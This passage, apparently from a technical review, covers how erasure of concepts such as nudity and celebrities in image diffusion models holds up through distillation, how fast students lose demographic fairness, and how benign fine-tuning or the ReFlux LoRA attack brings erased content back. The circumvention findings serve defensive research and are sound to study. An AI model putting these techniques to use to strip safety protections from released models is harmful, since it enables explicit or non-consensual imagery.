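| SFD | 99.6 | 5.35 | 99.0 | 18.82 | 1 |

SFD erased about as thoroughly as SalUn and had the best FID on both collections. But none of the other models was distilled, so the better FID doesn't show that erasing with SFD does less damage to image quality.

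The researchers also tried a two-stage version on CIFAR-10, distilling the model for 50,000 steps before adding the forgetting loss. It reached 99.5 percent erasure with an FID of 5.73 after about 1,500 further steps, more than ten times faster than the combined run. With more training, its picture quality declined, and the combined run ended with better results on both measures. This is a closer comparison of the two orders than either test of an erased teacher, because both runs used the same losses. However, the two-stage version gave forgetting more weight and did not average the student's weights over time, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

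For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Chen and colleagues report results only for the two-stage version, which erases the concept from a finished student. The combined run remains untested on text-to-image models. The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the celebrity, the percentage of inappropriate pictures on I2P, and the CLIP score (multiplied by 100).

| Model | Steps | Pitt | Jolie | Inappropriate | CLIP score |
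|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50 | 60.6 | 73.8 | 28.5 | 31.93 |
| One-step student, no erasure | 1 | not reported | not reported | 26.9 | 31.23 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 50 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 14.1 | 30.77 |
| ESD | 50 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 16.9 | 30.15 |
| SFD, two-stage | 1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 30.25 |

SFD was about as effective as the other methods at erasing the celebrities, but it spoiled fewer pictures. About a third of ESD's pictures contained no detectable face, compared with 2 percent of SFD's. This difference is to be expected, because SFD supplies a substitute for the erased concept.

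Nudity has no single substitute, so Chen and colleagues paired twelve kinds of human subject with explicit keywords and used guidance to steer the teacher's score away from those keywords. The resulting student had the lowest rate of inappropriate pictures but followed prompts less well than a student distilled without erasure. This second student was slightly safer than its teacher. Like the result for Stable Diffusion 1.5, this suggests that distillation doesn't always make a model less safe, at least on mild prompts.

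### Forgetting from sample pictures

SFD needs a prompt or label for the unwanted concept. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers generators that take no prompt. Its method, IDU, needs the teacher and sample pictures of whatever the student should not produce.

Suppose a teacher learned from ten equally common classes and the student should not produce two of them, automobiles and trucks, which made up 20 percent of the teacher's data. IDU trains the auxiliary network on a mixture of 20 percent sample pictures of these vehicles and 80 percent pictures from the student. If a fifth of the student's pictures still show the vehicles, vehicle pictures make up 36 percent of the mixture (20 percent from the samples and 16 percent from the student). Training the student to reduce the mismatch with the teacher pushes this share back towards 20 percent,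 which it reaches only when the student stops producing them. Leonov and colleagues prove that the ideal student reproduces exactly the remaining data if the share of samples in the mixture equals their share in the teacher's data.

The experiments used two kinds of teacher on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The percentages are the shares of 50,000 generated pictures that a classifier labelled as automobiles or trucks. The last two columns compare IDU's FID with that of a student whose teacher had been retrained without those two classes.

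| Teacher | Ordinary distillation | IDU | FID, IDU | FID, retrained teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 7.6 / 8.8 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 5.81 | 5.12 |
| Score-based diffusion | 10.1 / 10.7 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 3.15 | 2.82 |

The retrained teacher is the purest example of a clean teacher in this literature because it was never trained on the unwanted classes. But Leonov and colleagues report only its student's image quality, not how often the student generated automobiles or trucks.

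With IDU's theoretically correct share of 20 percent, the flow-matching student still produced each vehicle in more than 3 percent of its pictures, so the researchers raised the share to 60 percent. In longer flow-matching runs, the erased classes often began to return after about 20,000 updates, even though the student was still being trained to remove them, so a developer would have to choose carefully when to stop. The classes did not return with score-based diffusion, but a share of 90 percent ruined the pictures and left the vehicles about as common as in the teacher's output.

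SFD did slightly better than IDU at erasing aeroplanes on CIFAR-10. The classifier still found them in 0.36 percent of SFD's pictures and 0.58 percent of IDU's, with an FID of about 3.1 for SFD and 3.54 for IDU. IDU did better than the published results of UOT-Unlearn, another 2026 method, which edits a finished one-step generator. When erasing automobiles, IDU left them in 0.6 percent of pictures with an FID of 2.96, while UOT-Unlearn left them in about 2 percent with an FID of 9.90. IDU and UOT-Unlearn started from different generators because UOT-Unlearn's code was unavailable. IDU has no published results on text-to-image models, where collecting sample pictures of an unwanted concept could itself be a problem.

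### Why the student's starting weights matter

All these experiments measure what a student produces, which may not show how easily it could relearn the erased concept. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference in language models.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. They did the same with a new network that started from random weights, then trained all three models on Korean. Although their outputs had been almost identical, the formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised network learned the language about as slowly as the English-only model did. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division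 but kept addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

A perfect English-only model is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with teachers whose Korean or arithmetic they had suppressed by ordinary unlearning methods. Randomly initialized students again relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit depended on how good the teacher was. In the arithmetic test, the unlearning method RMU produced a teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62 percent on the wanted ones, and distillation helped less than it did with a better teacher.

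Image students usually start from the teacher's weights, which is a large part of why few-step distillation takes relatively little compute. FLUX SCFM is its teacher plus a LoRA, and the SFD student begins as a copy of a teacher that can still depict the concept. These students therefore resemble the formerly bilingual model more than the randomly initialised one. If image generators behave the same way, distilling an erased teacher may preserve the erasure in the student's outputs without making it harder to reverse.

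Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise, called UNDO, which partly damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise.

The student is unchanged at α = 0 and starts from scratch at α = 1 and β = 1. More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing, which is still far more than image distillation normally takes.

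Milder damage takes less computation to repair. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a released language model, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by an average of 4.9 percent. The researchers suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

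Nobody has published the corresponding experiment on image generators, which would distil an erased teacher into several copies of itself with increasing amounts of noise in the weights, then train each copy on a few explicit pictures and record how quickly nudity returned. Nor has anyone published a test of adversarial distillation with an erased teacher. Adversarial distillation changes a model more than SCFM does, and it might preserve less of the erasure or leave less of the original ability to be recovered.

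The nearest evidence comes from ReFlux, an attack that trains a LoRA to bring an erased concept back. Ziv and Sharif tried it on few-step models after erasure and found that it barely raised the unsafe rate. They suspect that ReFlux works poorly on these models for the same reasons as ordinary erasure, since it optimises much the same objective in reverse. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

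## SDXL and its fast versions: demographic bias after distillation

Demographic fairness depends on proportions, such as the share of women among the lawyers a model depicts, whereas erasure removes something from a model's pictures altogether. A student can therefore become less fair even if it can still depict everyone its teacher can. The main evidence comes from one research group, which found three few-step students of SDXL less fair than SDXL itself. The students are SDXL-Turbo, made by adversarial distillation; LCM-SDXL, a latent consistency model; and SDXL-Lightning, made by combining progressive and adversarial distillation.

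The group has published the comparison three times. *FAIntbench* (Luo, Deng et al., 2024) used 2,654 prompts. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang et al., 2024) enlarged the set to 47,040 prompts and used a better classifier. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) uses the same number of prompts and the same models as *BIGbench*, and its main scores for unspecified people match those in *BIGbench* to the hundredth of a point. *BiasIG* therefore presents the *BIGbench* results again and adds no independent evidence about distillation.

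### Prompts, classifier and reference populations

The larger prompt set covers 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics such as "rich" and "poor", and 11 social relations such as teacher and student. Implicit prompts, such as "a nurse", leave the person's sex, race and age open. Explicit prompts, such as "a male nurse", specify one of these, and they outnumber the implicit ones by almost nine to one. GPT-4o wrote details of the surroundings, clothing or expression for each prompt. Luo and colleagues included these details partly to keep weaker models from producing repetitive images, so the test may understate how alike a fast model's images are when the prompt is short.

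Every model made eight images per prompt. Mini-InternVL, a vision-language model, then classified the most prominent person in each image by sex (two categories), age (up to 30, 31 to 60, or over 60) and race (White, Black, East Asian or South Asian). Luo and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 195,028 photographs from FairFace, a collection of labelled faces. On 1,000 generated images, it agreed with the human annotators on sex every time, on race 98.6 percent of the time and on age 95.2 percent of the time. FAIntbench's classifier, a modified version of CLIP, was right about race only 76 percent of the time.

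For implicit prompts, Luo and colleagues compare the generated people with a reference population. They mostly use UN world population figures, but they use US labour statistics for sex and age within each occupation. A model therefore gets the top score for reproducing the current share of women among American engineers, and a lower score for an equal mix. Luo and colleagues describe these references as practical proxies and warn against treating them as universal fairness targets.

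For explicit prompts, the score is the percentage of images in which the person has the requested attribute. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 100, and higher scores mean fairer results.

| Test | SDXL (teacher) | SDXL-Lightning | SDXL-Turbo | LCM-SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasIG and BIGbench, implicit | 89.32 | 85.76 | 87.81 | 86.87 |
| BIGbench, explicit | 92.53 | 87.33 | 88.99 | 88.90 |
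| FAIntbench, implicit | 87.6 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| FAIntbench, explicit | 76.2 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 70.3 |

SDXL scores higher than all three students in every row. The agreement between the two tests is some evidence for this ranking, because other rankings changed completely between them. For example, PixArt-Σ, an unrelated generator, had the worst explicit score of the seven models in FAIntbench and the best of the eight in BIGbench.

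The size of the gaps is less certain. When Luo and colleagues had people label a sample of the FAIntbench images, their scores differed from the automatic ones by 6.8 percent on average, while the implicit bias scores of SDXL and its students differ by only about one point. The comparison is still valid if the classifier makes similar mistakes on all four models, but the human check covered SDXL and PixArt-Σ and none of the students.

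### What an implicit score means

The implicit score uses the cosine between two lists of shares, one for the generated people and one for the reference population:

score = ½ × (cosine + 1).

Suppose the reference is 60 percent men and 40 percent women, and a model generates 80 percent men and 20 percent women. The cosine is

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (√(0.8² + 0.2²) × √(0.6² + 0.4²)) = 0.942,

so the score is 0.971, or 97.1 on the scale in the table. A model that generates only men has a cosine of 0.832 and a score of 91.6. Leaving out women entirely therefore costs only 8.4 points.

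The score never falls below 50 because shares can't be negative, which keeps the cosine at 0 or above. In practice, the range is often much narrower. If 90 percent of the people in an occupation are women, a model that never depicts a man in that job still scores 99.7. For race, if the four groups were equally common in the reference, a model that depicted only White people would score 75.

A small difference in score can therefore reflect a visible difference in the pictures. In the 60/40 example, the score falls by about 1.6 points when the share of men rises from 80 to 86 percent, and by about 3.5 points when it rises from 80 to 93 percent. SDXL and its students differ by 1.5 to 3.6 points in BIGbench, which could mean changes of this size if the whole difference came from one attribute. But the published scores average over sex, race and age and over thousands of prompts, so the difference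 may equally come from small changes everywhere or large changes on a few prompts.

A model with a high score can also be unfair on some prompts. SDXL has the best implicit score of the eight general models in BIGbench, but for the prompt "an attractive person", 95 percent of the people it generated were White and all of them were young.

### Errors in the published totals

Some of the totals in *BIGbench* can't be right, because they are lower than every score they average. LCM-SDXL has a total of 86.09 for occupations but scores higher than that in all 15 groups of occupations. On social relations, all three students have totals below each of their group scores. SDXL's totals are consistent with its group scores.

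SDXL's totals are the average of its sex, race and age scores, with sex and race each counted twice. The table uses the same formula for the students.

| Implicit prompts | SDXL | SDXL-Lightning | SDXL-Turbo | LCM-SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, published | 89.48 | 86.90 | 89.08 | 86.09 |
| Occupations, recomputed | 89.48 | 86.90 | 89.07 | 89.09 |
| Social relations, published | 89.68 | 85.22 | 87.23 | 88.23 |
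| Social relations, recomputed | 89.68 | 87.22 | 89.23 | 89.23 |
| Characteristics, published | 88.17 | 85.58 | 87.09 | 87.45 |
| Characteristics, recomputed | 88.18 | 85.58 | 87.09 | 87.44 |

SDXL still leads on all three kinds of prompt. Lightning is far behind, by about 2.5 points, but Turbo and LCM-SDXL trail by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. If the recomputed totals are correct, the headline scores overstate how much fairness Turbo and LCM-SDXL lost.

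When Luo and colleagues tested Turbo ten more times with varying numbers of images, however, its implicit score averaged 87.1, lower than the published 87.8. They didn't repeat the test for SDXL. With discrepancies of this size, the scores for individual attributes are a better guide than the totals.

### Race changes most

The next table gives BIGbench's implicit scores for each attribute.

| Prompts and attribute | SDXL | SDXL-Lightning | SDXL-Turbo | LCM-SDXL |
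|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, sex | 95.90 | 96.36 | 95.48 | 96.19 |
| Occupations, race | 84.73 | 80.41 | 82.95 | 82.53 |
| Occupations, age | 86.14 | 80.95 | 88.51 | 88.00 |
| Characteristics, sex | 88.21 | 89.57 | 87.86 | 88.88 |
| Characteristics, race | 87.35 | 80.72 | 83.66 | 84.64 |
| Characteristics, age | 89.77 | 87.33 | 92.42 | 90.18 |

The clearest loss is in race, where every student scores lower than SDXL on both kinds of prompt. Lightning lost 4.3 points on occupations and 6.6 on characteristics. FAIntbench also found lower race scores for all three students, with 80.0 for Turbo, 78.9 for LCM-SDXL and 77.7 for Lightning, compared with 80.6 for SDXL. However, its classifier was much less accurate and divided people into five groups instead of four.

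The scores for sex barely changed, which is only weak evidence that the mix of men and women stayed the same. In occupations where one sex already dominates the reference, a student model could stop depicting the other sex with little effect on its score. The share of women generated for each occupation would be more informative.

Age scores show no consistent pattern after distillation. In BIGbench, Lightning's score fell, while Turbo's and LCM-SDXL's rose. In FAIntbench, Turbo's fell the most. Distillation therefore doesn't seem to make every demographic attribute less balanced, and a single overall score hides these differences.

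Luo and colleagues also measured whether a model's bias follows the tone of the prompt. If a model depicts too many White people for both "rich" and "poor", they call the bias ignorance. If it depicts too many for "rich" but too few for "poor", they call it discrimination. Their manifestation factor starts at 50 and rises with discrimination. In BIGbench it was 62.5 for SDXL, 62.6 for Turbo, 62.8 for LCM-SDXL and 65.7 for Lightning. By this measure, only Lightning links particular groups with favourable or unfavourable words noticeably more than SDXL does.

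### When the prompt specifies the person

On BIGbench's explicit prompts, SDXL got the requested attribute wrong in 7.5 percent of images. Its distilled versions got it wrong in 11.0 to 12.7 percent, about one and a half times as often. The problem with the implicit-prompt totals doesn't affect these, so this result is the more reliable of the two.

The students' failures on demographic attributes may reflect a general loss of prompt following rather than a specific demographic bias. Lin, Wang and Yang (2024), in *SDXL-Lightning*, reported a CLIP score of 26.48 for SDXL on ordinary captions, and 26.07 to 26.18 for the three students at four steps. A student that sometimes fails to follow "in a red coat" will also sometimes fail to follow "elderly". Luo and colleagues define explicit bias as a systematic failure on demographic attributes, but their score counts every miss, systematic or not,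 and they did not compare demographic attributes with neutral ones such as coat colour.

Users who add "Black" or "East Asian" to a prompt because a fast model depicts mostly White people will get the wrong result more often than with SDXL. Specifying one attribute can also change another. When Luo and colleagues added "South Asian" to the prompt "tennis player", the share of women in Turbo's images fell from 51 to 22 percent. They gave no corresponding figures for SDXL, so the shift may have existed before distillation.

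### Does the student harden its teacher's bias?

In FAIntbench, Luo and colleagues suggest that the teacher's outputs contain the biases of its training data, and that the student "solidifies" these biases by imitating them. This explains why a student is biased, but not why it would be more biased than its teacher. If the teacher depicts 80 percent of lawyers as men, a perfect imitator does the same. A more biased student would have to depict an even larger share as men.

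*BIGbench* offers a fuller explanation. It says that the teacher is more confident about common groups, and the student learns these better than rare ones. It also says that the student is smaller, so it uses simpler rules and loses unusual features. This explanation fits distilling a large classifier into a small one, where the student learns from the teacher's class probabilities. It doesn't fit SDXL-Lightning well, because Lightning has the same architecture as SDXL and learns to produce images.

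A student the same size as its teacher can still have less capacity. Lin and colleagues explain that a network run many times in a row can represent a more complicated relation between starting noise and finished picture than one run a few times. The teacher can turn two nearly identical patches of noise into very different pictures, while a few-step student's output tends to change more gradually with the noise, so some of the teacher's variety may disappear.

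Lin and colleagues deliberately gave up some of this variety when they made Lightning. At first, their discriminator received both the noisy starting point and the student's result, so it could check whether the teacher would have turned one into the other. The student couldn't reproduce all the teacher's sudden changes, and it sometimes produced people with two heads or joined bodies. They then continued the training without giving the discriminator the starting point. After that, the student's picture had to look convincing but no longer had to match the one the teacher would have made from the same noise. They argued that people care more about correct pictures than about covering the teacher's full range.

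This change removed most of the deformed figures, and Lin and colleagues report that Lightning still follows the teacher's layouts closely. But it also makes it easier for the student to replace a rare kind of person with a common one. Suppose a teacher depicts White people 70 percent of the time and each of three other groups 10 percent of the time. If the student squares these shares and rescales them to add up to 100 percent, it depicts White people 94 percent of the time. Real students don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how a general loss of variety can increase bias even when nothing in the training is specific to demographics.

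Two other training choices may have contributed to Lightning's lower scores. Lightning was trained to imitate SDXL at a guidance scale of 6, and guidance reduces variety. But this can't explain much of the gap, because Luo and colleagues ran SDXL at a scale of 7, which should have reduced variety at least as much. Lin and colleagues also selected training pictures by sharpness and, for one of their two collections, by an automatic aesthetic score. If that score favours pictures of some groups over others, the selection could have changed the mix of people Lightning learned from, but they did not report the demographics of the selected pictures.

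### Evidence for lost variety

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau measured variety directly for SDXL and its distilled versions. They generated 100 pictures for each of five prompts and used DreamSim, a learned measure, to calculate the average difference between pairs of pictures. Higher scores in the table mean more variety. "Hybrid" is their proposed fix, in which SDXL runs the first step and the distilled model runs the rest.

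| Prompt | SDXL | Distilled | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.484 | 0.347 | 0.461 |
| Sunset beach | 0.396 | 0.271 | 0.373 |
| Van Gogh art | 0.337 | 0.305 | 0.366 |
| Futuristic city | 0.237 | 0.198 | 0.283 |
| Cute puppy | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.265 |
| Average | 0.337 | 0.264 | 0.350 |

"Person" lost 28 percent of its variety, more than the average of 22 percent. The repair recovered over four-fifths of that loss.

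Gandikota and Bau found the repair by estimating, at each step, what the finished picture would look like. SDXL needed about 30 percent of its steps to settle the main structure of a picture, whereas the distilled models settled it in the first step. If the first step tends to produce the same few layouts, the later steps can only add detail to them.

The hybrid model takes 0.64 seconds per picture, about as long as the student, compared with 9.22 for SDXL. Its FID on everyday captions is 10.79, better than the student's 15.52 and SDXL's 12.74. The hybrid worked best when SDXL made the first step with almost no guidance, which suggests that guidance early in the process reduces variety. The main drawback is that users have to keep both models in memory. Skipping the student's first step avoids this and gives a better FID of 10.12, but the pictures match their prompts less well.

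These results make lost variety a plausible cause of the lower fairness scores, but the evidence is indirect. DreamSim responds to differences in pose, background, clothing and style as well as in people, and Gandikota and Bau did not count sexes, races or ages. Their FID test used SDXL-DMD, a student made by distribution matching, which Luo and colleagues did not test.

Some of the fairness results also don't fit a general loss of variety, which should have lowered the age scores along with the race scores. In BIGbench, the age scores of Turbo and LCM-SDXL rose. Lin and colleagues found that all three students had a worse FID than SDXL at four steps, and attributed this mainly to reduced diversity. Turbo had the worst FID of the three, yet Lightning had the lowest race scores. This mismatch in ranking is only a weak objection, because FID also depends on picture quality.

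Researchers could use the hybrid model to test this explanation by running the implicit prompts on each student with and without SDXL making the first step. If the race scores returned to SDXL's level, the early loss of variety would be the likely cause. If variety returned but the race scores stayed low, the student would have acquired a demographic bias of its own.

### Would a debiased teacher produce a fair student?

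These comparisons used an SDXL teacher that nobody had debiased, so they don't show whether debiasing survives distillation. A developer who has balanced the demographics of the people a source model generates needs to know this. Luo and colleagues tested three debiasing methods, but only on the undistilled Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neither Gandikota and Bau nor Lin and colleagues used debiased teachers.

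Whether debiasing carries over to a distilled model probably depends on how it works. Two of the three methods that Luo and colleagues tested, FairDiffusion and PreciseDebias, add attributes such as "female" or "Black" to the prompts in chosen proportions. They don't change the model's weights, so they can work with a distilled model too. PreciseDebias was the most effective of the three and raised the implicit score from 86.6 to 93.4. But such methods depend on the generator following the expanded prompt, which the fast versions of SDXL did less reliably. Adding a race to the prompt can also upset the balance between men and women, as the tennis player example shows.

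The third method, Finetune Fair Diffusion, changes the generator itself and reached 92.3. A student distilled from this generator would have to learn the new proportions, which may be harder than inheriting an erasure. A student that favours common outcomes will easily leave out something its teacher never depicts, but to stay debiased it has to keep generating people who would otherwise be rare.

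However, if the teacher is close to balanced, the student has less of a majority to exaggerate, so debiasing could survive distillation quite well. Under the squaring rule from the earlier example, a teacher that depicts 80 percent men would produce a student that depicts 94 percent, while a teacher at 55 percent would produce a student at 60 percent. Testing this would require distilling a debiased Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measuring its demographic bias before and after, which would take about as much computing as the distillation in Patel and colleagues' erasure test. A developer could also attach a separate debiasing adapter to the finished student, so that the debiasing would not have to survive distillation.

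The closest experiments concern models that classify images or text. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teacher models trained with eight debiasing methods. Bias here means relying on a misleading shortcut. In one task, a classifier must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities without using the person's sex as a clue. In another, a language model must judge whether one sentence follows from another without relying on how many words they share.

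Cheng and colleagues tested each model on ordinary examples and on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Teachers generally did better than their students, by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on the misleading ones, so the students lost more of the ability debiasing was supposed to provide. Larger teachers didn't reliably produce more robust students. Students trained directly with a debiasing method did about as well on the misleading examples as those that also learned from a debiased teacher.

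The researchers tried three remedies. Better or more balanced training data reduced the difference on misleading examples from 7.3 to 5.4 points. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller models reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights to 6.5. Cheng and colleagues also found that debiasing carried over better when teacher and student were similar in size. Few-step image students are usually the same size as their teachers and start from their weights, so they may keep more of a teacher's debiasing than these averages suggest. But a classifier gives one answer per input, so it doesn't have to preserve a range of outputs, which few-step generators have trouble doing.

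Distillation can also make a classifier fairer. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) studied the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With raw scores of 4 and 1 for two classes, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, and a temperature of 5 gives 65 and 35 percent. The student therefore learns more about the less likely class at the higher temperature.

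Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured fairness by how much a classifier's rates of positive predictions, true positives and false positives differed between groups. Higher distillation temperatures made the students fairer, sometimes fairer than their teachers, but not at extreme settings of 20 to 40. The result shows that distillation's effect on fairness depends on how the developer carries it out, but it doesn't show whether debiasing survives distillation, because the teachers had not been debiased.

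They also found that accuracy can change a lot for individual classes even when overall accuracy changes little. When they distilled one image classifier at a temperature of 2, overall accuracy fell only from 81.0 to 78.8 percent, but relative accuracy changed significantly for 397 of the 1,000 classes. At a temperature of 5, it changed significantly for 206.

Few-step image distillation has no exact equivalent of this temperature, because the student learns from pictures or velocities instead of class probabilities. The teacher's guidance scale may be the closest thing, since lowering it leaves more variety in the pictures the student learns from. Distilling the same debiased teacher at several guidance scales would show whether lower guidance preserves more of the teacher's demographic balance, and how much prompt following the student loses.

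## Fine-tuning on harmless pictures: how erased concepts return

Distillation somewhat encourages a student model to keep its teacher's protections, but the loss in ordinary fine-tuning does not address the erased concept. Most people who fine-tune a released model don't want to remove its protections, but *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that they can do so by accident, even by fine-tuning on pictures of Pokémon.

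### Nudity after training on cartoons

Kim and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, ESD and SDD. SDD trains the model to make the same prediction when given the concept's name as it makes with no prompt. In the earlier toy case, SDD's target is 2 and ESD's is −1.

They then fine-tuned the erased models for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of pictures. The first has 848 pictures of Pokémon and no humans. The second has pictures from the anime series Naruto. For the third, they selected 1,000 pictures from Danbooru, a site for anime-style illustrations. They excluded explicit pictures and checked the rest by hand, though some are still suggestive.

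The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. Each figure is an average across four prompt sets: two explicit ones, I2P, and one that adds the word "body" to the names of 50 countries. "Full" means both the erasure and the fine-tuning could change all the denoising network's weights, and "LoRA" means both used adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
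|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The rate rose in all twelve cases, most of all with the Danbooru pictures, which are closest to the erased concept. NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, and Kim and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences. But the new drawing style can't explain the increase, because the same fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate for the model without erasure.

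Little of the erasure remained on the most explicit prompts. After full fine-tuning on Danbooru, NudeNet flagged 71 percent of the ESD model's images on one explicit set, compared with 77 percent for the unerased model after the same training. On the country prompts, it flagged 15 percent for the ESD model and 43 percent for the unerased model. Nudity also increased on clean prompts, which the averages exclude, from 1 percent to 3 percent after training on Pokémon, 11 percent after Naruto and 9 percent after Danbooru.

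Fine-tuning did not raise the unsafe rate in one configuration, in which Kim and colleagues used ESD on the full weights and then trained a LoRA on Pokémon pictures. The share of images that NudeNet's whole-image classifier labeled unsafe went from 9.2 to 8.9 percent, although the share with detected body parts rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.3 percent. The classifier's figure rose to 13.6 percent with full fine-tuning instead of the LoRA, and from 3.9 to 20.0 percent when both steps used LoRA. The first combination is common in practice, since many users train a LoRA on whatever weights the developer released. But this is one result with one set of pictures, and LoRA training did bring back concepts in other experiments.

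### Nudity returns before the new style appears

Kim and colleagues also tracked how the pictures changed during fine-tuning, using the prompt "a sexy cute girl with a cat". The pictures were realistic at first and became cartoons after enough fine-tuning. The share of unsafe pictures rose steeply at the start, while the pictures became more like the training set only gradually. In the samples, nude figures appeared before the anime style did. This happened with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

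With very small training sets, nudity returned early and then declined as the model overfitted to the few pictures it had. With larger sets, the unsafe rate kept rising and reached about 70 percent in some SDD runs. A higher learning rate brought nudity back sooner. Stopping early is a poor safeguard, because the user would have to stop before the model had learned the new style.

According to Kim and colleagues, fine-tuning first undoes the erasure by moving the weights back towards their original values. This is plausible because the original weights were trained on a huge range of pictures, including drawings, and suited almost any picture. Moving back towards them may therefore be the quickest way to reduce the loss on new pictures.

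They looked for support by adding and subtracting the adapters' weights and comparing the resulting pictures. The safety adapter had mainly learned to suppress nudity. The adapter trained on Pokémon seemed to partly reverse that suppression as well as add the cartoon style. This fits their account, but the evidence consists of sample pictures for one basic prompt, with and without explicit words added. Measuring how far the weights move back during fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

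### Modular LoRA

If the new adapter learns to cancel the safety adapter, the obvious remedy is to remove the safety adapter while training the new one. Kim and colleagues call this Modular LoRA. The ordinary procedure gives

W = W₀ + S + F,

where W₀ stands for the original weights, S for the safety adapter and F for an adapter trained while S is attached. Modular LoRA gives

W = W₀ + S + F*,

where F* is an adapter trained on W₀ alone. The user attaches S again only to generate pictures. The two sums have the same form, but F and F* have learned different things.

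An example with one invented weight shows why this might work. Suppose the weight is originally 10 and the safety adapter adds −4, so the erased model uses 6. A value of 11 fits the new pictures best. An adapter trained on the erased model learns +5, of which 4 cancels the erasure. An adapter trained on the original model learns +1, and attaching both adapters gives 10 − 4 + 1 = 7, close to the erased value of 6.

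The table gives averages over the three sets of training pictures. The nudity rows show the percentage of images with exposed body parts, and the row for harmful content shows the percentage that the Q16 detector flagged. The Van Gogh row shows how closely pictures match the titles of his paintings, measured with CLIP. Lower figures mean less of the erased content.

| Erased content and method | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | Modular LoRA | No erasure, fine-tuned |
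|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 50.8 |
| Nudity, SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Harmful content, ESD | 41.4 | 66.6 | 48.7 | 79.7 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.165 | 0.314 |

Modular LoRA prevented most, but not all, of the re-emergence. With ESD and the Danbooru pictures, the nudity rate still rose from 4.5 to 8.5 percent. The rate of harmful content rose by 7 points on average, from an already high rate. Where Modular LoRA scores lower than the erased model did before fine-tuning, this doesn't necessarily mean the erasure is stronger, because cartoons contain less detectable nudity and look less like Van Gogh's paintings whether or not the model can imitate him.

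Modular LoRA doesn't seem to interfere much with what the user wants the model to learn. In DreamBooth tests, models that used it matched the subject and the prompt about as well as fully fine-tuned ones.

The main difficulty with Modular LoRA is that the person fine-tuning has to train the original model, without the erasure, and attach the safety adapter afterwards. Anyone able to do this can also leave the adapter out. A developer who publishes the two parts separately therefore gives up the advantage that Gandikota and colleagues saw in erasure, that users have no filter to switch off. Modular LoRA is better suited to a company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights to itself. Kim and colleagues also have this case in mind, and they describe the method as an intermediate solution. For released weights, an erasure that survives ordinary fine-tuning would be more useful,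 and other researchers have tried to train one.

### Other erasure methods and other concepts

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) reported the same problem in *Unstable Unlearning* a month before Kim's group, and for a wider range of methods. They erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, or four kinds of unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained the model for 1,000 steps on harmless pictures from the same area. After erasing celebrities, for example, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities.

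The table shows how often, in percent, a detector found the erased content before and after this training. Scissorhands, like SalUn, trains only the weights most relevant to the concept. EraseDiff also erases by fine-tuning. MACE combines LoRA training with a direct formula for the cross-attention weights, like UCE's.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
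| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | not reported | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0 → 36.7 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 | 0 → 13.3 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 | 0 → 10.0 |
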